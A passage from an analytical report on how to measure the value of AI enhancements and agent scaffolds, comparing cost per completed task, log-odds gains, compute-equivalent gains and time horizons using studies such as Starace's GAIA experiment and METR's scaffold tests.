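In self-refinement, the model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. In token budgeting, the model estimates how many tokens it needs and tries to stay within that number. Erol and colleagues conclude that techniques that improve accuracy only slightly rarely justify their cost.

The zeros for voting are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the break-even rule guarantees them, apart from chance and savings on shared input. The calculation also keeps the unenhanced models available, so a technique that tripled the cost would show a saving of 0% rather than a loss. The larger gains may come from very few problems. Each unsolved GPQA question adds a $58 fee, so self-refinement would save about 24.9% by solving one of four questions that all six models had failed. It could solve that question by luck, since a model guessing at random has a 90% chance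 of getting a four-choice question right at least once in eight attempts.

### Tokens and dollars in scaffold comparisons

Scaffolds offer better evidence because changing one can multiply the cost of an attempt with little effect on the score. The three scaffolds that Vats and Golev compared on 50 command-line tasks scored within 8 points of each other, but their token use per solved task, including tokens from failed attempts, differed widely.

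| Scaffold | Success rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tokens per solved task | Success rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Much of that gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. With Qwen, Goose's total is about 13,000 tokens per attempt over 18 turns, or roughly 700 per turn, compared with about 26,000 per turn for OpenCode. An agent normally resends its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn, so 700 tokens is implausibly low. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as a possible reason for the gap but consider the ratio robust because Goose does report a total. However, a reported total doesn't make the ratio reliable if it leaves out tokens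 that the other scaffolds include. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK is safer because both report the same kind of total, and they differ by only 1.4 to 1.8 times. With 50 tasks, the confidence intervals for those two overlap.

The scaffolds also failed in different ways, which affects H. OpenHands-SDK submitted plausible but wrong solutions on 6 tasks with Qwen and 8 with MiniMax, and the other two scaffolds never did. So its users have to check its work more carefully than OpenCode users do, although the two scaffolds have the same success rates.

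imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* avoids token counts by measuring rental time on its own graphics processors (GPUs). imec, a Belgian research institute, ran three coding scaffolds on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro with two open-weight models. Qwen3.8-27B ran on one processor at $4.54 an hour and GLM-5.3-Flash on four at $18.16 an hour. The last column divides the rental cost by the number of resolved tasks.

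| Model | Scaffold | Tasks resolved | Input tokens (millions) | Rental cost | Cost per resolved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Codex | 31 | 331 | $9.40 | $0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 33 | 446 | $10.26 | $0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Pi | 28 | 349 | $10.16 | $0.36 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Codex | 33 | 192 | $22.80 | $0.69 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 32 | 480 | $45 | $1.41 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Pi | 32 | 366 | $45 | $1.41 |

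imec gives a range of $0.35 to $0.70 "per resolved task", but those figures come from dividing by all 64 attempted tasks. The conclusion that a scaffold can double the bill holds either way, because the GLM runs resolved almost the same number of tasks. Tokens are a poor guide to the bill here. With Qwen, Claude Code used 35% more input tokens than Codex and cost only 9% more.

The figures for Pi leave out a recurring failure. imec excluded runs in which one or two agents got stuck in a loop and produced gibberish until a four-hour limit stopped them. With Qwen, a stuck agent would keep the processor rented for at least four hours. That would cost over $18 in total and raise the cost per resolved task from $0.36 to about $0.65. Users pay for such runs too, so C should include their cost until someone fixes the bug.

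Liu and Han compared the cost of three scaffolds at list prices for tokens. The most expensive cost less than 10% more than the cheapest on some models, but three to four times as much on another. The differences came from the instructions a scaffold sends at every step, how much history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. The scaffold that sends the least per step can still use the most tokens in total. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, in which token use nearly doubled but the score did not improve significantly, so the cost per completed task rose.

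### The cost of failed attempts

An average cost per attempt hides the fact that failures often cost more than successes. If a successful attempt costs s and a failed one costs f, the cost per completed task is

s + f(1 − R)/R.

If an agent succeeds on R = 50% of attempts, and a success costs s = $1 and a failure costs f = $10, a completed task costs $11 on average, of which $10 is spent on failed attempts. An enhancement that only made the agent give up earlier could therefore greatly reduce the cost per completed task without solving any more tasks.

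*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) tests replacing all of an agent's tools with a single one for running code, using Claude Code and Codex on computation tasks and 100 software repairs. Success rates stayed within 3 points. Compared with the cheapest alternative set of tools, the cost fell by 25% for Claude Code on computation and by 20% for Codex on repairs. It fell by 7% for Codex on computation and rose by 14% for Claude Code on repairs, but neither change was significant. Failures probably explain the 14% rise, which came mostly from tasks that some or all of the versions failed and shrank sharply on tasks that every version solved. The paper also cites earlier work in which failed runs used about ten times as much compute as successful ones.

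Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BAGEN* that agents should use their budget to decide what to do next, whereas most evaluations only add up the cost afterwards. They found that leading models keep using tokens on tasks they are unlikely to finish, and that stopping early saved 28 to 64% of the tokens on failed attempts. In the example above, that would cut the cost per completed task from $11 to between $4.60 and $8.20, provided the agent never stopped an attempt that would have succeeded.

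### Scores as a function of budget

C and R both depend on how much the agent is allowed to spend. METR's note therefore describes an agent with a curve, s(x), that gives its score after spending x. A benchmark score is one point on that curve. Researchers can instead fix a target score and compare how much each agent must spend to reach it, or fix the value of a success and let each agent spend the amount that maximizes value minus cost.

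A single measurement can be badly misleading. METR's note quotes a review of results for AlphaCode, an early program-writing system, whose accuracy rose from close to zero on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Going from 15% to 30% is a success multiple of 2, but if every retry costs the same, the cost multiple is 1,000 and the cost per solved problem rises about 500-fold.

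A token budget that is too small causes the opposite error, understating what an enhancement is worth. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that agents need more tokens for longer tasks, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Decoder reports that in AISI's research, about 8% of cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. AISI also found that newer models make better use of large budgets than older ones. An enhancement tested at a small budget on an old model may therefore look much weaker than at a larger budget on a new one.

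Two curves can show whether an enhancement reaches the same score for less money, reaches scores that the base model doesn't reach at any price, or simply gets the agent to spend more. In Lewis's experiment with a very small context window, the better scaffold raised the number of turns per complete solution from 76 to 91, so it doesn't break even by that rough measure of cost. But the comparison is unfair to the better scaffold, because the plain scaffold stopped when its window was full and couldn't take more turns whatever the budget. Retrying would probably have run into the same limit.

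### How fast dollar figures age

In Erol and colleagues' tests on AIME, o1 cost about $0.52 per attempt and solved 72.5% of the problems, or $0.72 per success. OpenAI's o3-mini, released eight weeks later, cost about $0.02 per attempt and solved 77%, or about $0.03 per success. A dollar figure for an enhancement to o1 would have been off by a factor of more than 20 within two months.

The same study fitted a curve to the lowest cost of solving a problem between May 2024 and February 2025 and found that this cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME. At those rates, the cost would fall in a year by a factor of about 25 on MATH-500 and about 3 on AIME. The cost includes the expert's fee, and much of the fall came from new models solving problems that had previously gone to the expert, so these rates don't measure how fast prices fell. METR quotes a separate study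 of prices which found that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive.

Prices also differ by token type and provider. GPT-4o's output tokens cost four times as much as its input tokens. Several companies may host the same open-weight model at different prices and with different performance. Caching has a large effect on the cost of running agents, which resend the conversation at every step, because providers often charge less for the part they have already processed.

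Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and an agent has a cached history of 100,000 tokens. Resending it costs as much as 10,000 new tokens. If a scaffold shortens the history to 30,000 tokens, the provider has to process the new version at full price, so that step costs the equivalent of 20,000 more new tokens. Each later step costs the equivalent of 7,000 fewer, so the change saves money overall only after three later steps, even though the token count falls from the first step.

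The ratio C*/C stays useful longer than either dollar figure, because the cost multiple and the break-even rule don't change if all token prices fall by the same factor. If a study reports new input, cached input and output tokens separately, later readers can apply current prices.

Repair costs don't fall with token prices, so expensive enhancements become more attractive as tokens get cheaper. If token prices in the earlier example drop tenfold and a repair still costs $100, the expected cost becomes $50.10 without the enhancement and $25.30 with it, a saving of $24.80 instead of $23. As the price of an attempt approaches zero, the saving approaches the gain in success rate times the repair cost H.

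### Comparison with paid human work

The value of H depends on who does the work and where. Erol and colleagues estimate $2.06 for a customer-service case and up to $58 for a GPQA Diamond question. An enhancement that breaks even at H = $8 would lose money on the customer-service case but save money on the GPQA question at the upper estimate. When they recalculated the fees with Indian pay rates, the upper estimate fell from $20 to $4.55 for an AIME problem and from $58 to $29 for a GPQA question. Cheaper models then looked somewhat better, because their failures cost less to repair.

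METR's note describes measures that compare an agent directly with a person. The simplest divides the cost of human work by the agent's cost to reach the same score. If an enhancement cuts the agent's cost for that score from $10 to $5, the ratio doubles. Another is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. If an agent matches or beats a person at budgets up to $500 but does worse at larger ones, its expenditure horizon is $500. An enhancement that raised the horizon to $1,000 would have a multiplier of 2.

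The expenditure horizon works for tasks where extra spending keeps improving the result, such as making a program faster. It has no finite value if the agent beats the person at every budget. It is also unstable when the agent's and the person's results improve with spending at similar rates, because a slight improvement in the agent then greatly changes the budget at which the two perform equally well. A small reference gap distorts a generation equivalent in a similar way.

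For many tasks the curves may not cross in any useful way. *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) discusses the claim that agents either can do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at any price. Where that holds, an enhancement that only makes attempts cheaper saves little, because the agent was already cheaper than a person. The large savings come from enabling agents to do tasks they couldn't do on any budget, which lowers the cost per completed task from infinity to a finite amount.

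## How the measures rank the same enhancements differently

For one base model on one benchmark, most of the measures rank enhancements in the same order, because they rise with the enhanced score p*, the only score that differs between enhancements. The base score p and the reference score q are fixed, so the error reduction and the generation equivalent divide the gain in points by constants and are proportional to it. The log-odds gain isn't proportional to the gain in points, but it also rises with p*, and so do the index points and months that researchers derive from it. The CEG rises too, because an unenhanced model needs more training compute to reach a higher score.

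The argument holds only if the reference model beats the base model and more compute raises the benchmark score. The first condition failed on BigToM and the second on AQuA, which is why a helpful enhancement looked harmful on each. The CEGs also have to be exact, because two enhancements with quite different scores can have the same lower bound if both beat the same larger model.

Measures that rank two enhancements in the same order can still disagree about how much better one is. Suppose one enhancement takes a model from 50% to 60% and another takes it from 50% to 75%. The second is 2.5 times as good in points and 2.7 times as good in log-odds. If 200 times the compute adds 20 points, as in the maths verifier example, the CEGs are about 14 and 750, which makes the second more than 50 times as good by that measure. The choice of measure therefore still matters to someone deciding how much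 extra to pay for the better enhancement.

The order itself can change only if something else does, such as the base models, the benchmarks, the weight given to different tasks, or whether the measure includes cost. A time horizon, for example, gives some tasks more weight than others. In METR's edited record, solving more short tasks raised Opus 4.6's score but lowered its 50% horizon.

### Starace's GAIA experiment

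Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions. In the results, the ranking of the scaffolds sometimes reverses depending on the base model, the benchmark and the cost. GAIA's questions have three levels of difficulty and require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used the 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions whose answers are public, and gave every model and scaffold pair three attempts per question.

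The baseline was Inspect's default ReAct loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, one copy of the model writes a plan, a second carries it out with tools, and a third accepts the answer or sends it back. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a single plan without tools and then follows it in a fresh prompt.

Starace registered the design and hypotheses before collecting data, but departed from the plan. Every scaffold was supposed to have the same tools, but ReAct had a web browser while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Any gain over ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the scaffold's structure and its tools. Starace also turned reasoning off for every model to control costs, and never submitted answers for GAIA's held-out test questions, which would have checked whether the models had memorised the public ones. The paper is a preprint by one independent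 researcher, which is another reason for caution about its numbers.

When some of the Claude agents tried to fetch a web page, Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own published software couldn't read, which ended 314 runs early. All 314 used one of the two structured scaffolds. Starace reports the results in two main ways, one that counts these runs as failures and one that leaves them out.

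### Points against log-odds

The table shows how much each model gained at Level 2 when it switched from ReAct to its most accurate scaffold. It excludes the runs that the fault ended. The error reductions and log-odds gains are calculated from Starace's counts of correct answers.

| Base model | With ReAct | With best scaffold | Points (95% interval) | Error reduction | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
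| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% (planner-actor-rater) | 27.9 (21 to 35) | 63% | 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% (planner-actor-rater) | 22.1 (11 to 33) | 46% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% (planner-actor-rater) | 19.3 (10 to 29) | 28% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 86.0% (planner-then-executor) | 16.7 (9 to 24) | 54% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 82.2% (planner-then-executor) | 5.8 (−2 to 13) | 25% | 0.36 |

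Gemini ranks fourth by percentage points gained but second by error reduction and log-odds. It started at 69%, so it had only 31 points left to gain, and it gained more than half of them. Haiku gained more points but still fails half the questions. Converting the log-odds gains to index points or months would keep Gemini second, because the conversion divides every gain by the same constants.

The data only weakly support either order in the middle of the table. The intervals for Sonnet, Haiku and Gemini overlap heavily in points. In log-odds, Sonnet and Gemini are nearly tied, and two more correct answers out of 215 would have put Sonnet ahead. Starace also fitted a regression that gives every question its own difficulty, to address the objection that log-odds mislead when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Across both levels, the gains from each model's better scaffold are 1.29 for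 Opus, 1.19 for Sonnet, 1.15 for Gemini, 0.67 for Haiku and 0.48 for GPT-5.5, which keeps Gemini ahead of Haiku but puts it behind Sonnet.

GPT-5.5 may not have gained anything, because the relevant comparison is the direct one with ReAct, and its interval includes zero. Starace calls GPT-5.5 a borderline case because the interval for the gap between its best and worst scaffolds excludes zero, but that gap can't be negative, so its interval would almost always exclude zero. Picking the better of two scaffolds after seeing the scores also somewhat inflates every gain in the table.

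### The runs that ended early

If the runs that the fault ended count as failures, the order in points changes to Gemini (16.7), Opus (14.0), Haiku (11.2), Sonnet (9.7) and GPT-5.5 (5.8). Gemini moves from fourth to first although none of its runs changed.

Starace treats the version without these runs as the corrected one. That is reasonable, since the fault has nothing to do with the scaffolds' quality, but the lost runs were probably harder than average. The fault tended to occur after Inspect had trimmed older web addresses from a conversation, which happens in long runs. Opus lost 43 planner-actor-rater runs at Level 2, and its gain exceeds Gemini's if more than 7 of them (about 16%) would have been right. Opus got 84% of its other runs right, so its first place looks safe. Sonnet would need more than 18 of 43 (42%), and Haiku more than 14 of 41 (34%). Sonnet got 74% of its other runs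 right and Haiku 51%, so Haiku's lead over Gemini in points is the least secure.

### Steps between models

Generation equivalents put the same gains much further apart. With ReAct, Sonnet scored 3.5 points below Opus, so its 22.1-point gain is worth 6.3 steps from Sonnet to Opus. Haiku's gain is worth 0.9 of the step from Haiku to Sonnet with ReAct. Sonnet's scaffold is therefore worth seven times as much as Haiku's, though the two gains differ by less than 3 points. With the planner-actor-rater scaffold on both Sonnet and Opus, the gap between them is 9.3 points and Sonnet's gain is worth 2.4 steps.

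Opus has the largest gain, but the study includes no larger Anthropic model to serve as its reference. Using GPT-5.5 with ReAct as the reference for every model avoids this problem and changes the order again. Gemini's gain is 2.4 times its gap to GPT-5.5, compared with 1.4 times for Opus, 0.9 for Sonnet and 0.4 for Haiku. Gemini comes first largely because it was already close to GPT-5.5. If every model gets its best scaffold before the gaps are measured, GPT-5.5 falls behind Gemini and Opus, so the generation equivalents for those two models become negative.

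### Cost per correct answer

Ranking the enhancements by cost almost exactly reverses their ranking by points. The costs are Starace's, per correct answer at Level 2, and again exclude the runs that the fault ended.

| Base model | With ReAct | With most accurate scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.49 | $0.23 | −53% |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.51 | $0.29 | −43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.83 | $0.55 | −33% |
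| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.82 | $0.97 | +18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.57 | $0.75 | +33% |

Opus goes from first to last, and GPT-5.5 from last to second. Sonnet with the planner-actor-rater scaffold is the most expensive of the fifteen combinations at Level 2. Counting the lost runs raises its cost to $1.20 per correct answer, because Anthropic's service had already processed tokens in them. Starace calculated the costs from logged tokens and list prices. The logs miss some charges, such as those for searches the provider runs, so Starace presents the figures only as a rough guide to relative cost.

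For Opus, the planner-actor-rater scaffold multiplied the cost per attempt by 2.0 and the success rate by 1.5, so it fails the break-even rule. It would have failed even if it had made Opus perfect, because Opus started at 56% and could improve its success rate by a factor of at most 1.8. Opus used about 314,000 tokens per attempt with both this scaffold and ReAct, and it made fewer tool calls with this scaffold (7.6, compared with 12.9). The scaffold cost more because the provider had to process and store 59,000 new tokens for later reuse, compared with 17,000 under ReAct, and new tokens cost far more than reused ones. The scaffold probably used more new tokens because the planner, actor and rater each work from a different prompt, so less of the earlier processing can be reused.

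The size of the reversal also depends on choosing the most accurate scaffold. Opus scored 82.4% with the planner-then-executor scaffold, at $0.60 per correct answer. With the planner-actor-rater scaffold it scored 1.3 points higher, a difference well within the noise, and each correct answer cost about a quarter more.

Score and cost per correct answer rank two scaffolds differently for Haiku on the same set of questions. The planner-then-executor scaffold lowered Haiku's score from 31% to 24%, but it also cut the cost per correct answer from $0.83 to $0.47. The planner-actor-rater scaffold raised the score to 51% but cost more than $0.47 per correct answer. A user who could recognise right answers for free and retry until one arrived would therefore choose the planner-then-executor scaffold, despite its lower score. In practice, that user would run into questions that Haiku never solves.

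The ranking by money saved depends on H, the cost of repairing each wrong answer. At H = $1, Gemini's new scaffold saves 31 cents per question, GPT-5.5's saves 21 cents and Haiku's saves 17 cents, while Opus's and Sonnet's each lose a few cents. Opus overtakes Gemini when H reaches about $4. From about $10 upwards, the ranking by money saved matches the ranking by points, because the differences in running cost are small compared with the repair costs. Researchers who report only points are in effect assuming that wrong answers are expensive and tokens are nearly free.

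### Different questions and different scaffolds

The models rank differently by points gained on the easier Level 1 questions. Sonnet gained 13.4 points from its best scaffold, Gemini 5.7, GPT-5.5 3.8 and Haiku 2.4. Opus, which had the largest gain on the harder questions, gained only 0.6.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the Claude models, the gap between best and worst scaffold did shrink with strength at Level 1, from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but at Level 2 the three gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. One explanation Starace offers is a ceiling at Level 1. That ceiling would have to be below 100%, because the log-odds gain for Opus was also close to zero at Level 1. The best Level 1 scores of Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 all lie between 83% and 85%. If about 15% of the questions are faulty or too hard for current models, Opus had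 already reached the ceiling with ReAct.

The two structured scaffolds have identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of structure. At Level 2, the planner-actor-rater scaffold beat the planner-then-executor scaffold by 26 points with Haiku and lost to it by 11 points with Gemini. With the other three models, the differences were below 5 points and not statistically significant. The two scaffolds therefore rank in opposite orders for Haiku and Gemini, even when both comparisons are in points. The ranking of the agents themselves may be more stable. Starace cites an evaluation of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable.

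### Compute multipliers and running costs in the 2023 survey

The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues has an older example of enhancements ranking differently by benefit than by the compute they require. Some rows of its summary table are shown here, with the one-time compute as a share of training compute and the running compute as a multiple of what the model uses without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | CEG | One-time cost | Running cost |
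|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier that picks among 100 maths solutions | > 26 | 0.05% | 200× |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | > 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | none | 5× to 50× |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | > 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT (web browsing for question answering) | > 13 | 0.01% | 1× |
| LATS (agent that searches over possible programs) | > 10 | none | 80× |
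| Chain-of-thought prompt | > 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Verifier trained on feedback for each step | about 8 | 0.001% | 1× |
| AlphaCode's selection of programs to submit | about 6 | 0.45% | under 2× |

The verifier ranks above Toolformer by CEG but far below it by the compute needed to run the model, which the verifier multiplies by 200 and Toolformer leaves unchanged. By the survey's own formula, fine-tuning took about 5 × 10^18 operations for the verifier and about 10^19 for Toolformer, so the verifier needs less compute overall for a small number of questions. If writing or rating a token takes a third of the compute of training on it, the verifier loses this advantage after roughly ten thousand questions.

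But the verifier's CEG of 26, against Toolformer's 20, doesn't show that the verifier is the better enhancement. Both numbers are lower bounds, so Toolformer's true value could be higher than the verifier's. They differ only because Toolformer's small model had somewhat more training than the verifier's, which left a smaller gap to GPT-3. The two enhancements were also tested on different tasks.

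The baselines also differ. Davidson and colleagues compared the verifier with a GPT-3 fine-tuned on the same kind of maths problem, but they compared Toolformer with GPT-3 without tools or extra training, which is easier to beat. They compared step-by-step feedback, which improves a verifier, with a system that already had one. This is why the better verifier has a CEG of 8 while the older type has more than 26. It is also why the running cost of step-by-step feedback is 1×, since the baseline already generates many candidate solutions. A developer who picked enhancements from the top of this table would choose the older verifier over the improved one.

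Davidson and colleagues note that enhancements with a higher CEG tend to cost more to fine-tune or run. Ranking by CEG alone therefore tends to favour expensive techniques. Someone who wants to show once that a model can do something dangerous would rank the same techniques differently from a company that answers millions of questions a day, because the cost of a single use is negligible.

### Large effects on GAIA and none in METR's test

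Starace's 28-point gain seems to conflict with METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), in which neither commercial scaffold did significantly better than METR's own. Earlier METR tests with a few other models had also suggested that the commercial scaffolds were probably no better. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, had listed the lack of such a test among METR's three main problems, and its correction describes the result as "no difference". That is too strong, because the post's other two complaints, wide confidence intervals and too few long tasks, could also cause METR to miss a difference. METR's interval for the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for instance, runs from 75 to 350 minutes.

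Imprecision can't explain the whole conflict. At the slopes estimated from METR's data for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5's log-odds gain of 0.36 corresponds to a horizon multiplier of 1.5 to 1.8, which METR's test could easily have missed. Opus's gain of 1.40 corresponds to a multiplier of 5 to 11. The conversion is rough because the slopes come from other tasks, but METR would have noticed an effect anywhere near that size.

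Much of the conflict comes from the baselines. METR compared each commercial scaffold with the better of its own two, while Starace compared the structured scaffolds with an unmodified default. If Starace's baseline is instead the second-best scaffold for each model, Opus's gain falls from 27.9 points to 1.3, Sonnet's to 3.5 and GPT-5.5's to 4.3. Gemini's is still 10.9, and Haiku's doesn't change, because the default, ReAct, was already its second-best scaffold. For three of the five models, then, the GAIA results fit METR's. The choice between two good scaffolds matters little, but a poor one can lower the score a lot.

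The tasks also differ. An agent can do most of METR's by running commands, but many GAIA questions depend on finding a fact on the web, so replacing a browser with a search tool could change the GAIA score a great deal. On the ten Level 2 questions that came with a document, Gemini and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% with ReAct, so their gains came entirely from the other questions. Starace didn't run ReAct with the search tool, which would show how much of the 28 points comes from tools.

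A third difference is that Starace's models were newer and ran without reasoning. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan first may partly replace the missing reasoning. If so, the gain would shrink with reasoning turned on. For OpenAI's models, neither study found a significant improvement over ReAct or Triframe.

### The measures side by side

The table compares the measures by the baseline each one needs, how well its results carry over to other tasks, whether it includes the cost of using the enhancement, and how well it holds up as models change.

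| Measure | Baseline and references | Other tasks | Cost of use | As models change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-equivalent gain | Base model, plus scores and training compute of unenhanced models | Can differ hugely between benchmarks | Left out | May change with model size; recent training compute is often secret |
| Points | Base model only | Apply to similar tasks | Left out | Shrink as base scores near 100% |
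| Error reduction and log-odds gain | Base model only | Sensitive to faulty tasks and mixed difficulty | Left out | Easier to compare across base scores than points |
| Generation equivalent | Base model and two named models, with or without the enhancement | Breaks down where the named models score alike | Left out | Readers forget the named models |
| Index points and months | Base model, many benchmarks and a yearly rate of progress | Broad only if researchers rerun most of the index | Left out | Months shrink when progress speeds up |
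| Horizon multiplier | Base model on the same tasks, with human times | Mostly software so far | Left out, though token limits affect it | Fails when agents outgrow the longest tasks |
| Cost per completed task | Cost and success rate of the base model | Depends on the tasks and on free checking and retries | Included | Dollar figures age within months; ratios last longer |
| Expected cost with repairs | The same, plus the cost of a repair | Depends on who repairs the failure | Included | Approaches points times repair cost as tokens get cheaper |
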